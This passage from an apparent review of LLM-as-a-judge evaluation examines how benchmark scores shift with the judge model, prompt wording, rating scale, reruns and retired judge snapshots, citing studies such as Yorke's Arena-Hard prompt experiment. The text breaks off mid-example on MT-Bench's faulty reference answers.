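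Much larger upgrades clearly help on questions with a right answer, as JudgeBench scores from 2024 to 2026 show. But a newer version number alone doesn't reliably mean a better judge. Before switching, a benchmark builder can run the old and new judges on the same human-labelled answers, preferably ones similar to the benchmark's own. Even if the new judge is more accurate, its scores won't be comparable with earlier ones, so the old results need rejudging too.

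### Do a study's conclusions survive a new judge?

Most researchers who use a judge are deciding something, such as which version of a model to keep. For them, changing the judge matters only if it changes the decision. Two recent papers tested whether it does by giving different judges the same answers and instructions.

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers where one is marked as better. Two settings matter most: the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, and β, which affects how far it can drift from its starting point. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with the same nine combinations of these settings and scored the results on four chat benchmarks.

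Two open models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, served as judges, with the same prompts, answer orders, sampling settings and treatment of ties. The table shows Spearman's correlation between the two judges' rankings of the nine combinations. "Elo" is a rating based on comparisons with a pool of models from the Arena, and the last column averages the four benchmarks after putting them on a common scale.

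| Size of trained model | Arena-Hard v2.0 | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Elo | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.53 | −0.17 | 0.27 | −0.73 | −0.27 |
| 1.7B | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 8B | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| 14B | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

For models of 1.7 billion parameters or more, the combined ranking hardly depended on the judge, so conclusions about which settings work better, such as the finding that the best settings for one size often fail at another, would probably hold with either judge. The judges agreed more than in Ayyagari's Arena-Hard results, even though the candidates here were versions of the same model. One reason may be that the settings made a big difference. Based on Elo ratings, the best 4B version should beat the worst in about 84% of comparisons.

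Single benchmarks were less dependable. With only nine combinations, a correlation must be about 0.7 to be clearly distinguishable from chance, and the correlations on MT-Bench were lower than that for the 8B and 14B models. Someone who tuned a 14B model on MT-Bench alone could well have chosen different settings with a different judge. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so small differences between the judges are less likely to cancel out than across four benchmarks.

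For the 0.6B models, the judges didn't agree at all on the combined ranking. Mahadik and colleagues suggest that the smallest models' answers may have been too similar to tell apart. That would explain correlations near zero, but not the correlation of −0.73 on the Elo test, where one judge tended to favour the settings that the other ranked low. The judges may have rewarded opposite features of these answers, but one extreme value among 20 correlations could also be due to chance.

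The experiment has no reruns to compare these numbers with. The judges ran at a temperature of 0.6 on the Elo test, so each judge's rankings would have varied somewhat from run to run. This variation may explain some of the disagreement between Qwen and Gemma there.

The judge mattered less in *OmniAssistBench* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which tests assistants that watch a video and help the user over several turns. In one conversation, a user making coffee asks for the next step. Each of the 685 questions comes with a reference answer and up to three key points that a good reply must include. GPT-5 normally scores the replies from 0 to 5, and the researchers convert the average to a 0–100 scale. To test the effect of the judge, they had GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 score the same replies by the same rules.

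| Candidate model | GPT-5 | GLM-5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.4 | 69.0 | 68.0 |
| MiMo-V2-Omni | 53.8 | 53.4 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 51.2 | 49.6 | 53.8 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 46.0 | 45.8 | 44.0 |

For each candidate, the scores from any two judges had a correlation above 0.75. The three judges agreed on the best and the worst model, and no overall score moved by more than 4.2 points. The order of the middle two depended on the judge, with Qwen3-Omni finishing 0.2 points ahead of MiMo-V2-Omni under DeepSeek and behind it under the other two. Sun and colleagues conclude that the scores are reliable whichever judge is used. That conclusion is fair for large gaps between models, but a gap of two or three points would be too small to rely on.

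Scores for single skills changed much more than overall scores. On questions about a detail from earlier in the video, MiniCPM-o 4.5 scored 37.6 with GPT-5 as the judge and 55.0 with GLM-5. Fewer than 47 questions tested this skill, so a few different verdicts could change the score a lot. A claim that a model is weak at one skill is therefore more likely to depend on the judge than a claim about its overall score.

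The reference answers probably help explain why the overall scores were so stable. The largest shift in an overall score was about 4% of the scale, while the judges' average MT-Bench scores in Ayyagari's experiment differed by about 20%. The two experiments used different judges and tasks, so comparing them doesn't prove that the references caused the difference in stability. But a judge checking for three listed points has less room to apply its own standards than one deciding how good a travel blog post is.

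## How much do scores change when the judging prompt is rewritten?

A judging prompt combines several choices, and two careful researchers could reasonably make each of them differently:

- *Criteria*: the qualities the judge should look for, and which of them matter most.
- *Task description*: what the prompt tells the judge about where the request came from.
- *Reasoning*: whether the judge writes its own answer or an explanation before the verdict.
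- *Output format*: a label, a number, or a structured format such as JSON that a program can read easily.
- *Scale*: how many verdicts the judge can choose from, and which numbers stand for them.
- *Examples*: sample answers with the verdicts they deserve.

In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025), the judge's own answer, the explanation, the example and the JSON format can each be included or left out, which gives 16 possible prompts for each scoring scale. Lushtaku and colleagues took their default prompt, which asks for two scores from 0 to 10, from a search over such choices.

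The choices made in writing a judging prompt also affect each other. Under Arena-Hard's prompt, the judge answers the request itself and then compares both answers with its own. Limiting the judge's output to a label prevents this, so that change of format also removes some of the reasoning. Most experiments therefore compare whole prompts, and it is often unclear which instruction changed the scores.

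### Eight prompts for the same answers

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, took the 500 hard requests in Arena-Hard v2.0, about half coding and half maths, and kept two models' answers fixed. GPT-4.1 mini was the candidate and o3-mini the baseline. GPT-4.1 then judged every pair of answers under eight prompts, which combined three choices:

- Criteria: Arena-Hard's own, which include helpfulness, relevance, concision and creativity, or an accuracy-first version in which a correct answer beats a more helpful but less correct one.
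- Output: reasoning followed by a verdict, or the verdict label alone.
- Description: none, or a sentence telling the judge that the request comes from a coding-assistance task.

Yorke used a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, and ran the default prompt three times and each of the other seven twice, all on the same day.

The judge saw each pair in both orders and chose one of five labels each time. Yorke scored the labels from −2 (baseline much better) to +2 (candidate much better) and averaged the two orders. A positive average counts as a win for the candidate, a negative one as a loss and zero as a tie. The benchmark score is 50 plus 25 times the mean of these averages, so 50 means the two models are level.

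| Judging prompt | Score | Change from default | Outcomes that differ from default's | Outcomes that differ on a rerun | Excess | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.5 | – | – | 21.2% | – | 18.5% |
| Default + description | 53.9 | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 | 18.2% |
| Accuracy-first | 53.0 | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 | 21.1% |
| Accuracy-first + description | 53.1 | −0.35 | 28.2% | 19.3% | 7.9 | 19.3% |
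| Label only | 49.4 | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 | 43.5% |
| Label only + description | 49.9 | −3.52 | 37.7% | 7.0% | 23.6 | 41.0% |
| Accuracy-first, label only | 49.5 | −3.96 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 | 52.7% |
| Accuracy-first, label only + description | 49.7 | −3.71 | 44.3% | 3.4% | 32.0 | 50.6% |

The three runs with the default prompt had similar scores (52.8, 54.0 and 53.5), but on average two runs gave different outcomes on 21.2% of requests. Of the 496 requests with complete verdicts, only 131 had the same outcome in all 17 runs.

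Ayyagari's judges changed at most 5.2% of their Arena-Hard verdicts on a rerun. Yorke's figure is probably higher because the two models are so closely matched that many comparisons are close, and because each outcome depends on two verdicts. A tie in one order and a slight preference in the other also counts as a win or a loss, but counting these cases as ties lowers the figure only to 19.3%.

### Subtracting the changes that would happen anyway

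The default and label-only prompts gave different outcomes on 41.6% of requests. Some of those outcomes would have changed on a rerun with no edit to the prompt, so Yorke subtracts the average of the two prompts' own test-retest disagreement:

$$41.6 - \frac{21.2 + 5.6}{2} = 41.6 - 13.4 = 28.2.$$

To see why the average is the right amount to subtract, take a single request. Suppose the first prompt gives outcome k (win, tie or loss) with probability p_k, and the second gives it with probability q_k. Two runs of the first prompt differ with probability 1 − Σp_k², two runs of the second with probability 1 − Σq_k², and one run of each with probability 1 − Σp_k q_k. If the runs are independent, then

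$$\Big(1-\sum_k p_kq_k\Big)-\frac{1}{2}\Big[\Big(1-\sum_k p_k^2\Big)+\Big(1-\sum_k q_k^2\Big)\Big]=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k(p_k-q_k)^2.$$

The result is zero when both prompts give each outcome equally often, and positive otherwise.

The excess can also be positive because one prompt is steadier than the other. If the default gives a win half the time and a tie half the time, while the label-only prompt always gives a tie, the two differ in 50% of comparisons. Reruns of the default also differ 50% of the time and reruns of the label-only prompt never do, so subtracting the average of those two rates leaves an excess of 25 points. Subtracting only the default's rate shows how many more outcomes would change than on a rerun of the default. That difference is 20.5 points for the label-only prompt, 5.7 for the accuracy-first criteria and 2.1 for the coding description, though the last could be zero.

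### Why opposite changes cancel in the score

Between the first two runs of the default prompt, 105 outcomes changed, 56 towards the candidate and 49 towards the baseline, so the changes mostly cancelled out. If each change were worth half a win, the net difference of seven would move the score by 7 × 0.5 / 497, or 0.7 points. If all 105 had gone the same way, the score would have moved by 10.6 points. The actual change was 1.2 points, partly because the score also depends on how strongly the judge prefers an answer.

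A one-point difference can still change a model's rank on a leaderboard. Yorke scored the three identical runs of GPT-4.1 mini with Arena-Hard's own method and ranked it among 27 other models with published results. It came 11th, then 7th, then 11th again, because several models scored within about two points of it.

The changes don't cancel out for anyone who uses single verdicts, for example to train a model on the preferred answers. As in Ayyagari's experiment, the unstable verdicts are mostly close calls. A rerun changed 43.4% of outcomes where a separate run of the default prompt had produced a tie, compared with about 5% where the judge had shown a strong preference. Rewriting the prompt also changed some of the clear verdicts. Among requests with strong preferences, the seven other prompts changed the outcome about 8 to 10 percentage points more often than reruns did.

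### What happens when the judge gives only a label

Asking the judge for only the label had the largest effect, changing 41.6% of outcomes relative to the default prompt. Of that total, 31.4 percentage points came from wins or losses that became ties, 6.2 from ties that became wins or losses, and only 4.0 from wins that became losses or the reverse. The candidate went from a small lead to roughly level.

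Extra ties explain only part of that drop. Ties pull a score towards 50, but if the new prompt had turned wins and losses into ties at random, the candidate would still have led by more than two points. The new prompt must also have hurt the candidate more than the baseline.

A tie here can mean that the judge called the answers equal in both orders, or that it preferred whichever answer came first, so its two verdicts cancelled. Yorke describes the label-only judge as calling far more ties, but the tie rates don't show which kind these were. Position bias is a plausible cause, since Soumik's short prompt also produced many more conflicting verdicts from Claude Sonnet 4 than a prompt with step-by-step reasoning. It would also fit the low test-retest disagreement of 2.0% to 7.0%, because a judge that relies on position can be very consistent between runs. Disagreement may also be low because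 a judge that writes no explanation has less text that could vary.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the label-only prompt with Arena-Hard's criteria also drops the judge's own answer, the instruction to correct mistakes and the advice on ambiguous requests. The two accuracy-first prompts differ less, since neither asks for the judge's own answer and the rest of the text is nearly the same. Removing the reasoning from the accuracy-first prompt still lowered the score by about 3.5 points and raised the tie rate from 21.1% to 52.7%, so most of the effect probably comes from the missing reasoning.

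Yorke had no human verdicts for these answers, so the experiment can't show which prompt is more accurate. But a developer who chose a prompt only for repeatability would pick the accuracy-first, label-only version, even though it failed to separate the two models on more than half of the requests.

### New criteria with almost the same score

Changing the criteria had a much smaller effect. The accuracy-first prompt moved the score by half a point, which could easily be chance, and 26.9% of outcomes differed from the default's. Rerunning the default prompt produced about three quarters as many differences. The new criteria did change some winners, though. They reversed the winner on 5.1% of requests, compared with 2.0% when the default was rerun.

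The choice of requests may explain why the score barely changed. In coding and maths, a wrong answer is rarely helpful, so a judge looking for helpfulness and one looking for accuracy should usually pick the same winner. The judging criteria might matter much more for creative writing or advice.

In one test, a programming request included three worked examples. The candidate's program failed all three, and the baseline's passed them. In a May 2026 run, the judge decisively favored the faulty program under the default prompt but chose the working one under the accuracy-first prompt. When Yorke reran the default prompt in August, the judge chose the working program, so its first verdict may have been a chance error.

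The coding description had the smallest effect of the three choices, and most of that effect came from requests it described wrongly. It raised disagreement 5.5 points above the test-retest level on maths requests, which the prompt called coding assistance, and 2.2 points on coding requests, where the true effect could have been zero.

### Does the prompt matter as much as the judge?

Yorke also kept the default prompt and replaced GPT-4.1 with each of two other judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the score by 3.97 points and changed 35.0% of outcomes. Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the score by only 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of outcomes, 19.0 percentage points more than a rerun of the default did. For the label-only prompt, the increase over a rerun was 20.5 percentage points, so removing the reasoning changed about as many outcomes as switching to Gemini did.

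Different judges also agreed with each other much less than one judge agreed with itself across two runs. Weighted kappa, which counts a near miss as partial agreement, was 0.435 between GPT-4.1 and Gemini, 0.549 between GPT-4.1 and Claude, and 0.763 between two runs of GPT-4.1.

The judge comparison is less reliable than the prompt comparison because Yorke ran each replacement judge once, in May, with different software and settings, and turned off Gemini's built-in reasoning. All of the results come from one benchmark and one pair of models, chosen because they were nearly tied. A pair with a clear winner would probably show much smaller changes.

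### More detailed prompts and stricter judges

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested a wider range of judges on simpler tasks, none of which involved dialogue. Ten reasoning models rated the sentiment and toxicity of single sentences and, separately, checked answers to difficult exam questions. The prompts came in three lengths: a bare instruction, one with a few examples, and a long one with detailed rules, more examples and a step-by-step procedure.

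For the exam questions, each judge saw a question, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer and the correct answer, and marked Gemini's answer correct or incorrect. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. The length of the prompt made little difference to their accuracy, but changed the kind of mistakes they made. The share of errors that were wrong answers marked as correct, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff call leniency, fell from 81.3% with the bare prompt to 52.4% with the long one.

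That fall sounds enormous, but it concerns only the few answers that the judges got wrong. With 600 answers and 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes about 21 errors:

| | False acceptances | False rejections | Effect on the candidate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt, leniency 81.3% | 17 | 4 | +13 answers, or 2.2 points too high |
| Long prompt, leniency 52.4% | 11 | 10 | +1 answer, or 0.2 points too high |

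The candidate's score therefore drops by about two points, although the judge is no more accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend short prompts because the extra detail did not improve accuracy. But the long prompt is better for a benchmark score by this calculation, because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out.

Switching the judge model changed leniency by 23.2 points on average, more than changing the amount of detail (18.1) or how long the model reasoned (2.3). On questions where most but not all of the judges agreed, all of GPT-5.5's errors were false rejections and all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's were false acceptances. Gemini may have been lenient because a related model wrote the answers.

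For most questions, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the verdict shared by at least 90% of the judging set-ups as the truth, so the high accuracy is partly circular. Changing the amount of detail altered 2.5% of verdicts, but some of those would probably have changed anyway, and they did not rerun any set-up unchanged to measure how many.

Their finding that the judge matters more than the prompt is compatible with Yorke's results. All ten of their judges reason internally before replying, whatever the prompt asks for. GPT-4.1 does not, so forbidding an explanation removes all of its visible reasoning. The effect of asking for only a label may be much smaller for a reasoning model.

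### Which scale should the judge use?

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the judges rate the sentences on four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 with decimals, and 0 to 100. They converted every rating to the 1–7 scale and compared it with the average rating from 10 or 15 people. Across all the set-ups, a judge's average rating was 0.11 points from the human average.

The judges did worst when rating toxicity from −3 to 3, scoring sentences 0.31 points too high on average. In one case, changing the scale alone moved the average by 0.93 points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that judges read the zero as "neutral". A harmless sentence should get a −3, which converts to 1 out of 7, but a 0 converts to 4. Longer prompts that described each point on the scale reduced the problem. With this scale included, the choice of scale affected toxicity scores slightly more than the choice of judge did.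 Without it, changing the scale moved the average by only 0.07 points.

The two finer scales, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, did somewhat better than the other two, with a typical error on a single sentence of 0.44 points compared with 0.55. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, where people and judges agreed best on a scale from 0 to 5.

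Twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on three scales. The table shows the intraclass correlation between the students' average ratings and the models'. This version of the correlation is also lower when a judge scores everything too high or too low.

| Scale | All six benchmarks | MT-Bench only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.517 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.570 |
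| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.470 |

Li, Zhao and colleagues changed only the range of numbers, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff also changed how finely a judge could rate. Li, Zhao and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater could give 3.7 out of 5 instead of 74 out of 100 without losing precision. Averages of human ratings are rarely whole numbers, so a judge restricted to whole numbers from 1 to 7 would miss them by about 0.25 points on average, even if it always chose the nearest one. One step on the finer scales is worth only 0.06 points on the 1 to 7 scale. Rounding could therefore explain part of the finer scales' advantage, and the trouble with zero probably explains another part.

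The evidence for the 0 to 5 scale is also weaker than it looks from the pooled figures. Its lead over 0 to 100 is much too small to rely on with 150 items. The 0 to 10 scale came last, but the human raters were also least consistent with each other on it, while the models were slightly more consistent on it than on the other two. It came first on MT-Bench, the only chat benchmark of the six, but with 25 items each correlation there has a standard error of about 0.15, so those results hardly favour any scale.

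Both sets of results fit the advice to let the judge use intermediate values and avoid a scale with zero in the middle. Otherwise, the scale's range seems to have little effect on how closely the judge agrees with people.

However, doubling a judge's score out of 5 doesn't reliably produce the score it would have given out of 10. Li, Zhao and colleagues converted each judge's ratings to a common range and correlated them across the three scales. The correlation would be 1 if changing the scale only stretched the same ratings to fit a new range. On MT-Bench, it was 0.87 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.48 for Mistral 7B. The judges ran with random sampling, so some of the disagreement between scales would probably have appeared on a rerun with the same scale.

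### The same instructions in different words

A judge's verdict can also change when the new prompt means the same thing as the old one. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured this in *JudgeSense* with 25 judges and 880 items, using pairs of prompts such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also gave each judge the same prompt twice so that they could subtract its test-retest disagreement, much as Yorke did.

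| Task | Possible verdicts | Agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Which passage better answers a query? | A or B | 3.4 points |
| Which MT-Bench answer is better? | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Is the statement accurate? | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| How coherent is the summary? | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| The same ratings, grouped as high or low | 4–5 or 1–3 | 7.4 points |

Rewording the prompt changed ratings far more than choices between two options, mainly because a five-point scale has more possible answers. Grouping the ratings into high and low recovered more than half of the lost agreement. Most disagreements on the full scale were also small. For instance, Gemma 4 31B gave the same coherence rating under both wordings for 84.8% of summaries, but its weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.941.

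Among the judges consistent enough to measure, the loss of agreement on MT-Bench pairs ranged from zero for one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash to 13.1 points for Llama 4 Scout. Larger models didn't consistently lose less agreement. Qwen3 32B lost less than the 14B version on MT-Bench pairs but more on coherence and on choosing between passages. The judges tested include no OpenAI models and few of the largest models. The average loss on MT-Bench may be smaller than 4.5 points because several judges came from the same companies and may share weaknesses.

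Rewording the prompt can appear to have little effect on a judge that already disagrees with itself when the prompt stays the same. DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated its coherence rating on 67.0% of items when the wording was unchanged and on 61.6% when it changed. That drop of 5.4 points is well below the average of 18.1, but this judge had little agreement to lose. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore left out any result where a judge matched itself on fewer than 90% of reruns. That rule would have excluded Yorke's default prompt, so disagreement between reruns may hide some of the effect of new criteria.

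It is also easy to change a prompt's meaning by accident. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one of its prompts reversed the meaning of the answers, so a judge that correctly followed both that prompt and an unreversed one appeared to contradict itself. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two supposedly equivalent prompts produced different majority winners in 5 of 20 cases, but the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions. The test used only ten questions, each judged by two small OpenAI models, and many were close calls that could have changed on a rerun.

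*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert et al., 2026) tested five judges at a temperature close to zero, using five wordings of each judging prompt: the original and four paraphrases written by Claude 3 Opus. For MT-Bench-style ratings from 1 to 10, agreement across the five wordings was low, with an average kappa of only 0.28. When a fixed prompt was repeated five times, kappa was 0.89 over all tasks. For yes-or-no questions about dialogue, such as whether a reply is interesting, average kappas across wordings were between 0.26 and 0.39.

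People given the same five wordings had a kappa of 0.80. This may overstate their advantage over the judges, because Subasic, Levert and colleagues rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1 and don't mention doing the same for the judges. If they used the usual conversion from a scale of −1 to 1, the human figure was 0.60 before rescaling, still much higher than the judges'.

No wording was reliably better than the others. On three datasets with human ratings, the original prompt ranked third or fourth of the five, but its correlation with those ratings was never more than 0.02 below the best. Telling the judge that it is an expert evaluator, or using a list of criteria instead of a paragraph, did not consistently change how well the judges agreed with each other. A developer is therefore unlikely to find the best wording by following general rules.

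Rewording the prompt changed the rankings of dialogue models much less than it changed single ratings. Subasic, Levert and colleagues ranked four models under all five wordings, using 100 samples per task. With the MT-Bench-style prompt, the ranking was the same under every wording on one dialogue dataset, and the average Kendall's tau between wordings was 0.80 on another. Kappa can be low while the ranking stays stable if a new wording lowers the scores of all the models.

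The rankings were least stable when the judges checked short factual answers from the SQuAD dataset, where the average tau was 0.18. Subasic, Levert and colleagues conclude that tasks with definite answers are more vulnerable to rewording. But individual ratings of correctness were more consistent than ratings of dialogue, with an average kappa of 0.47, so the judges weren't worse at this task. More likely, all four models answered most of these easy questions correctly. Their scores would then be almost equal, and a few changed ratings could reorder them.

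## Does reusing a benchmark's original judging prompt make scores comparable?

Researchers often copy a benchmark's original judging prompt word for word, hoping to make their scores comparable with published ones. This removes one source of difference, since the prompt's wording can change the scores, but other parts of the judging protocol have often changed by the time a new study runs.

### The case for copying the prompt

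If two studies use different judging prompts, a reader can't tell whether a higher score comes from better answers or from a prompt that produces higher scores. Using the same prompt removes that doubt and takes no extra work.

Reusing the original prompt also makes it harder for researchers to tune the prompt in favour of one model. In Yorke's experiment, GPT-4.1 mini scored 53.5 against o3-mini with Arena-Hard's own prompt and 49.4 with a version that asked only for a label. A researcher who wanted o3-mini to win could have chosen the second prompt and given a plausible reason, such as lower cost. Lushtaku and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their software, which lets users change the judge, its temperature and its prompt. They supply a default configuration and encourage users to publish the file that records a run's settings.

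Copying the original prompt also seems to let a team compare one new model with the dozens on an existing leaderboard without running them all again.

Researchers who reuse the original prompt can still choose the judge, the baseline and the scoring rule, or run the benchmark several times and report only the best result. In Yorke's experiment, GPT-4.1 mini moved between 11th and 7th place across unchanged reruns, so a developer could have published only the best run while following the original prompt exactly.

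A prompt that works well with one judge may not work as well with another. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 agreed with people when it used the MT-Bench prompts. Another judge might agree with people more or less often with the same prompts, so its agreement has to be tested separately.

### One benchmark name, three kinds of score

Three recent studies used MT-Bench and Arena-Hard v2.0 in quite different ways.

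In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models with feedback on whether an answer meets a stated principle, such as clarity. They mostly followed the benchmarks' usual set-ups, but for MT-Bench they used a later GPT-4 snapshot as the judge, with reference answers that people had checked.

Mahadik and colleagues, who compared settings for DPO training, kept the original prompt templates of Arena-Hard v2.0, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2 but used two open models as judges. On Arena-Hard v2.0 and MT-Bench, they also changed the baseline, comparing each trained model with its pre-DPO version.

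Lushtaku and colleagues kept the benchmarks' questions but used one judging prompt of their own throughout.

| | Wang, Zeng and colleagues | Mahadik and colleagues | Lushtaku and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench judge | GPT-4-0125-preview | Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, separately | Gemma 4 31B |
| Meaning of an MT-Bench score | Average rating out of 10 | Win rate against the model before DPO | Win rate against GPT-4 |
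| Arena-Hard v2.0 judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, separately | Gemma 4 31B |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 baseline | o3-mini | The model before DPO | o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash |

The best MT-Bench score is 9.50 in the first study and 0.85 in the third, so few readers would compare the two directly. The Arena-Hard scores are easier to mistake for comparable ones because all three studies report them as win rates. But in the first study, a score of 50% means that a model matches o3-mini, while in the second it means that DPO made no difference.

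Keeping the original prompts therefore did not make Mahadik and colleagues' scores comparable with a leaderboard. But they only needed to find out which training settings worked best, and all versions of a model faced the same opponent, judge and prompt. On MT-Bench, they always showed the trained model's answer first. If the judge favours first answers, this would raise every win rate, which would distort a comparison with another paper but largely cancel out between two versions of one model.

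Lushtaku and colleagues state that their scores are not directly comparable with the published leaderboards. Their table of differences from the original benchmarks includes reasons besides the prompt. For example, they used GPT-4's stored answers as the MT-Bench baseline, while the official default for pairwise comparison is GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model. They also expect scores to change between versions of their own software. They say researchers should rerun every model instead of copying earlier scores, unless the versions match exactly.

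### The original judges are disappearing

Many of the original judges are no longer available, which makes it hard to match the whole protocol. The table lists the judges and baselines reported by Lushtaku and colleagues and by Wang, Zeng and colleagues, with shutdown dates from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page and its later list of upcoming shutdowns. It includes m-Arena-Hard, which translates Arena-Hard's prompts into 23 languages.

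| OpenAI snapshot | Use in benchmarks | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | Baseline for Arena-Hard v0.1 | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | Judge and baseline for AlpacaEval 2, judge for Arena-Hard v0.1 | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | MT-Bench judge in *RLBFF* | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | Judge for MT-Bench, under the name "gpt-4" | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Judge for m-Arena-Hard v2.0, and for WildBench in *RLBFF* | 23 October 2026 |
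| o3-mini-2025-01-31 | Baseline for Arena-Hard v2.0's hard prompts | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Judge for m-Arena-Hard v0.1 | 14 January 2027 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Default judge in Arena-Hard v2.0's code | 14 January 2027 |

OpenAI announced the October shutdowns in April, and by November its list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included those models. The April announcement also gave an October shutdown date for gpt-4-1106-preview, but a developer pointed out in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that this snapshot had already stopped working in March.

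The name "gpt-4" is ambiguous. By 2026 it pointed to gpt-4-0613, a snapshot from 13 June 2023. MT-Bench also dates from June 2023, so its earliest scores may have come from the earlier gpt-4-0314.

Losing access to a benchmark's baseline model harms comparability less than losing access to its judge. Arena-Hard includes stored answers from its baseline, gpt-4-0314, so a new model's answers can still be compared with them. A retired judge's saved verdicts also remain available, but the judge can't grade a new model's answers, so new models can't join the original leaderboard on equal terms.

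The provider's recommended replacement may also be retired soon. For the models it shut down in March, OpenAI recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1. It plans to retire GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, so a benchmark that switched to either would need another new judge within ten months. These retirements also affect recent work, including OmniAssistBench, a 2026 benchmark that normally uses GPT-5 as its judge, and Yorke's main prompt experiment, which used the GPT-4.1 snapshot due to be retired in January. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown, but few academic groups are likely to do this.

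Lushtaku and colleagues also mention these retirements but get some details wrong. They write that AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard used GPT-4o as the judge, although their table correctly lists GPT-4 Turbo. In the announcement they cite, OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o only from ChatGPT and left it available to developers.

### When a benchmark has more than one official protocol

Even when every model is still available, the "original" protocol can be unclear. Arena-Hard v2.0's code uses GPT-4.1 as the default judge. According to Yorke, however, the documentation treats Gemini 2.5 with style control (the correction for length and formatting) as the official judge and suggests GPT-4.1 for people who use OpenAI's interface. A researcher can therefore use either judge and truthfully call it the benchmark's own.

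The choice of judge model affects the ranking. Wang, Zeng and colleagues report that with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the top seven models all came from OpenAI. Gemini 2.5 Pro came eighth, only slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 mini. With Gemini as the judge, only two OpenAI models ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Chatbot Arena in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first and GPT-4.1 mini ranked 34th.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1 has a severe bias towards OpenAI's models, and they chose Gemini as the judge for that reason. The evidence is suggestive, but Arena visitors ask about a wide range of topics, while Arena-Hard v2.0 is mostly coding and maths, where OpenAI's models may really have been stronger. Gemini ranked two competitors above itself, but it could still be overrating its own answers.

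WildBench's default judge has apparently also changed. Its 2024 paper used GPT-4 Turbo, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues describe a GPT-4o snapshot as the default.

Arena-Hard's script calculates its style-control correction from all the judgments stored on the user's computer, so two people with different stored judgments can get different scores from the same verdicts. Wang, Zeng and colleagues ran the recommended script without generating any new answers and compared the results with the official leaderboard.

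| | DeepSeek R1 | QwQ-32B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official leaderboard, with style control | 58.0 | 43.5 | 14.5 |
| Local run, with style control | 50.1 | 35.6 | 14.5 |
| Without style control | 48.0 | 38.1 | 9.9 |

Both models scored 7.9 points lower in the local run than officially, so the gap between them stayed the same. But comparing a local score with an official one can mislead. A new model that scored 52 locally would seem to be six points behind DeepSeek R1's official score, even though it was two points ahead of R1 locally.

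Wang, Zeng and colleagues therefore dropped style control. The scores without it were the same on every computer they tried, but they include any advantage a model gets from length or formatting. Another solution is to use the same collection of judgments as the leaderboard. Yorke scored GPT-4.1 mini together with the published judgments of 27 other models and got 48.0%, close to the published 48.6%.

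The same model scored about 53 with the same prompt and answers on Yorke's own scale, which omits style control and gives less weight to strong preferences. Changing the scoring rule alone can therefore change whether GPT-4.1 mini seems better or worse than o3-mini.

The candidate's answers can also differ between studies. The main results of *RLBFF* used the same judge and prompt as the table, but DeepSeek R1 scored 57.4 on Arena-Hard v2.0 without style control, compared with 48.0 in the table. Wang, Zeng and colleagues generated answers with their own settings, allowing up to 16,384 tokens each, and may have used a different version of R1. Either could explain the higher score.

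### When the original protocol contains mistakes

MT-Bench's reference answers for maths and reasoning came from GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues checked the answers to all 40 of these questions by hand and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. (That is 37.5%, though the paper prints 35%.)

One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The standard formula gives

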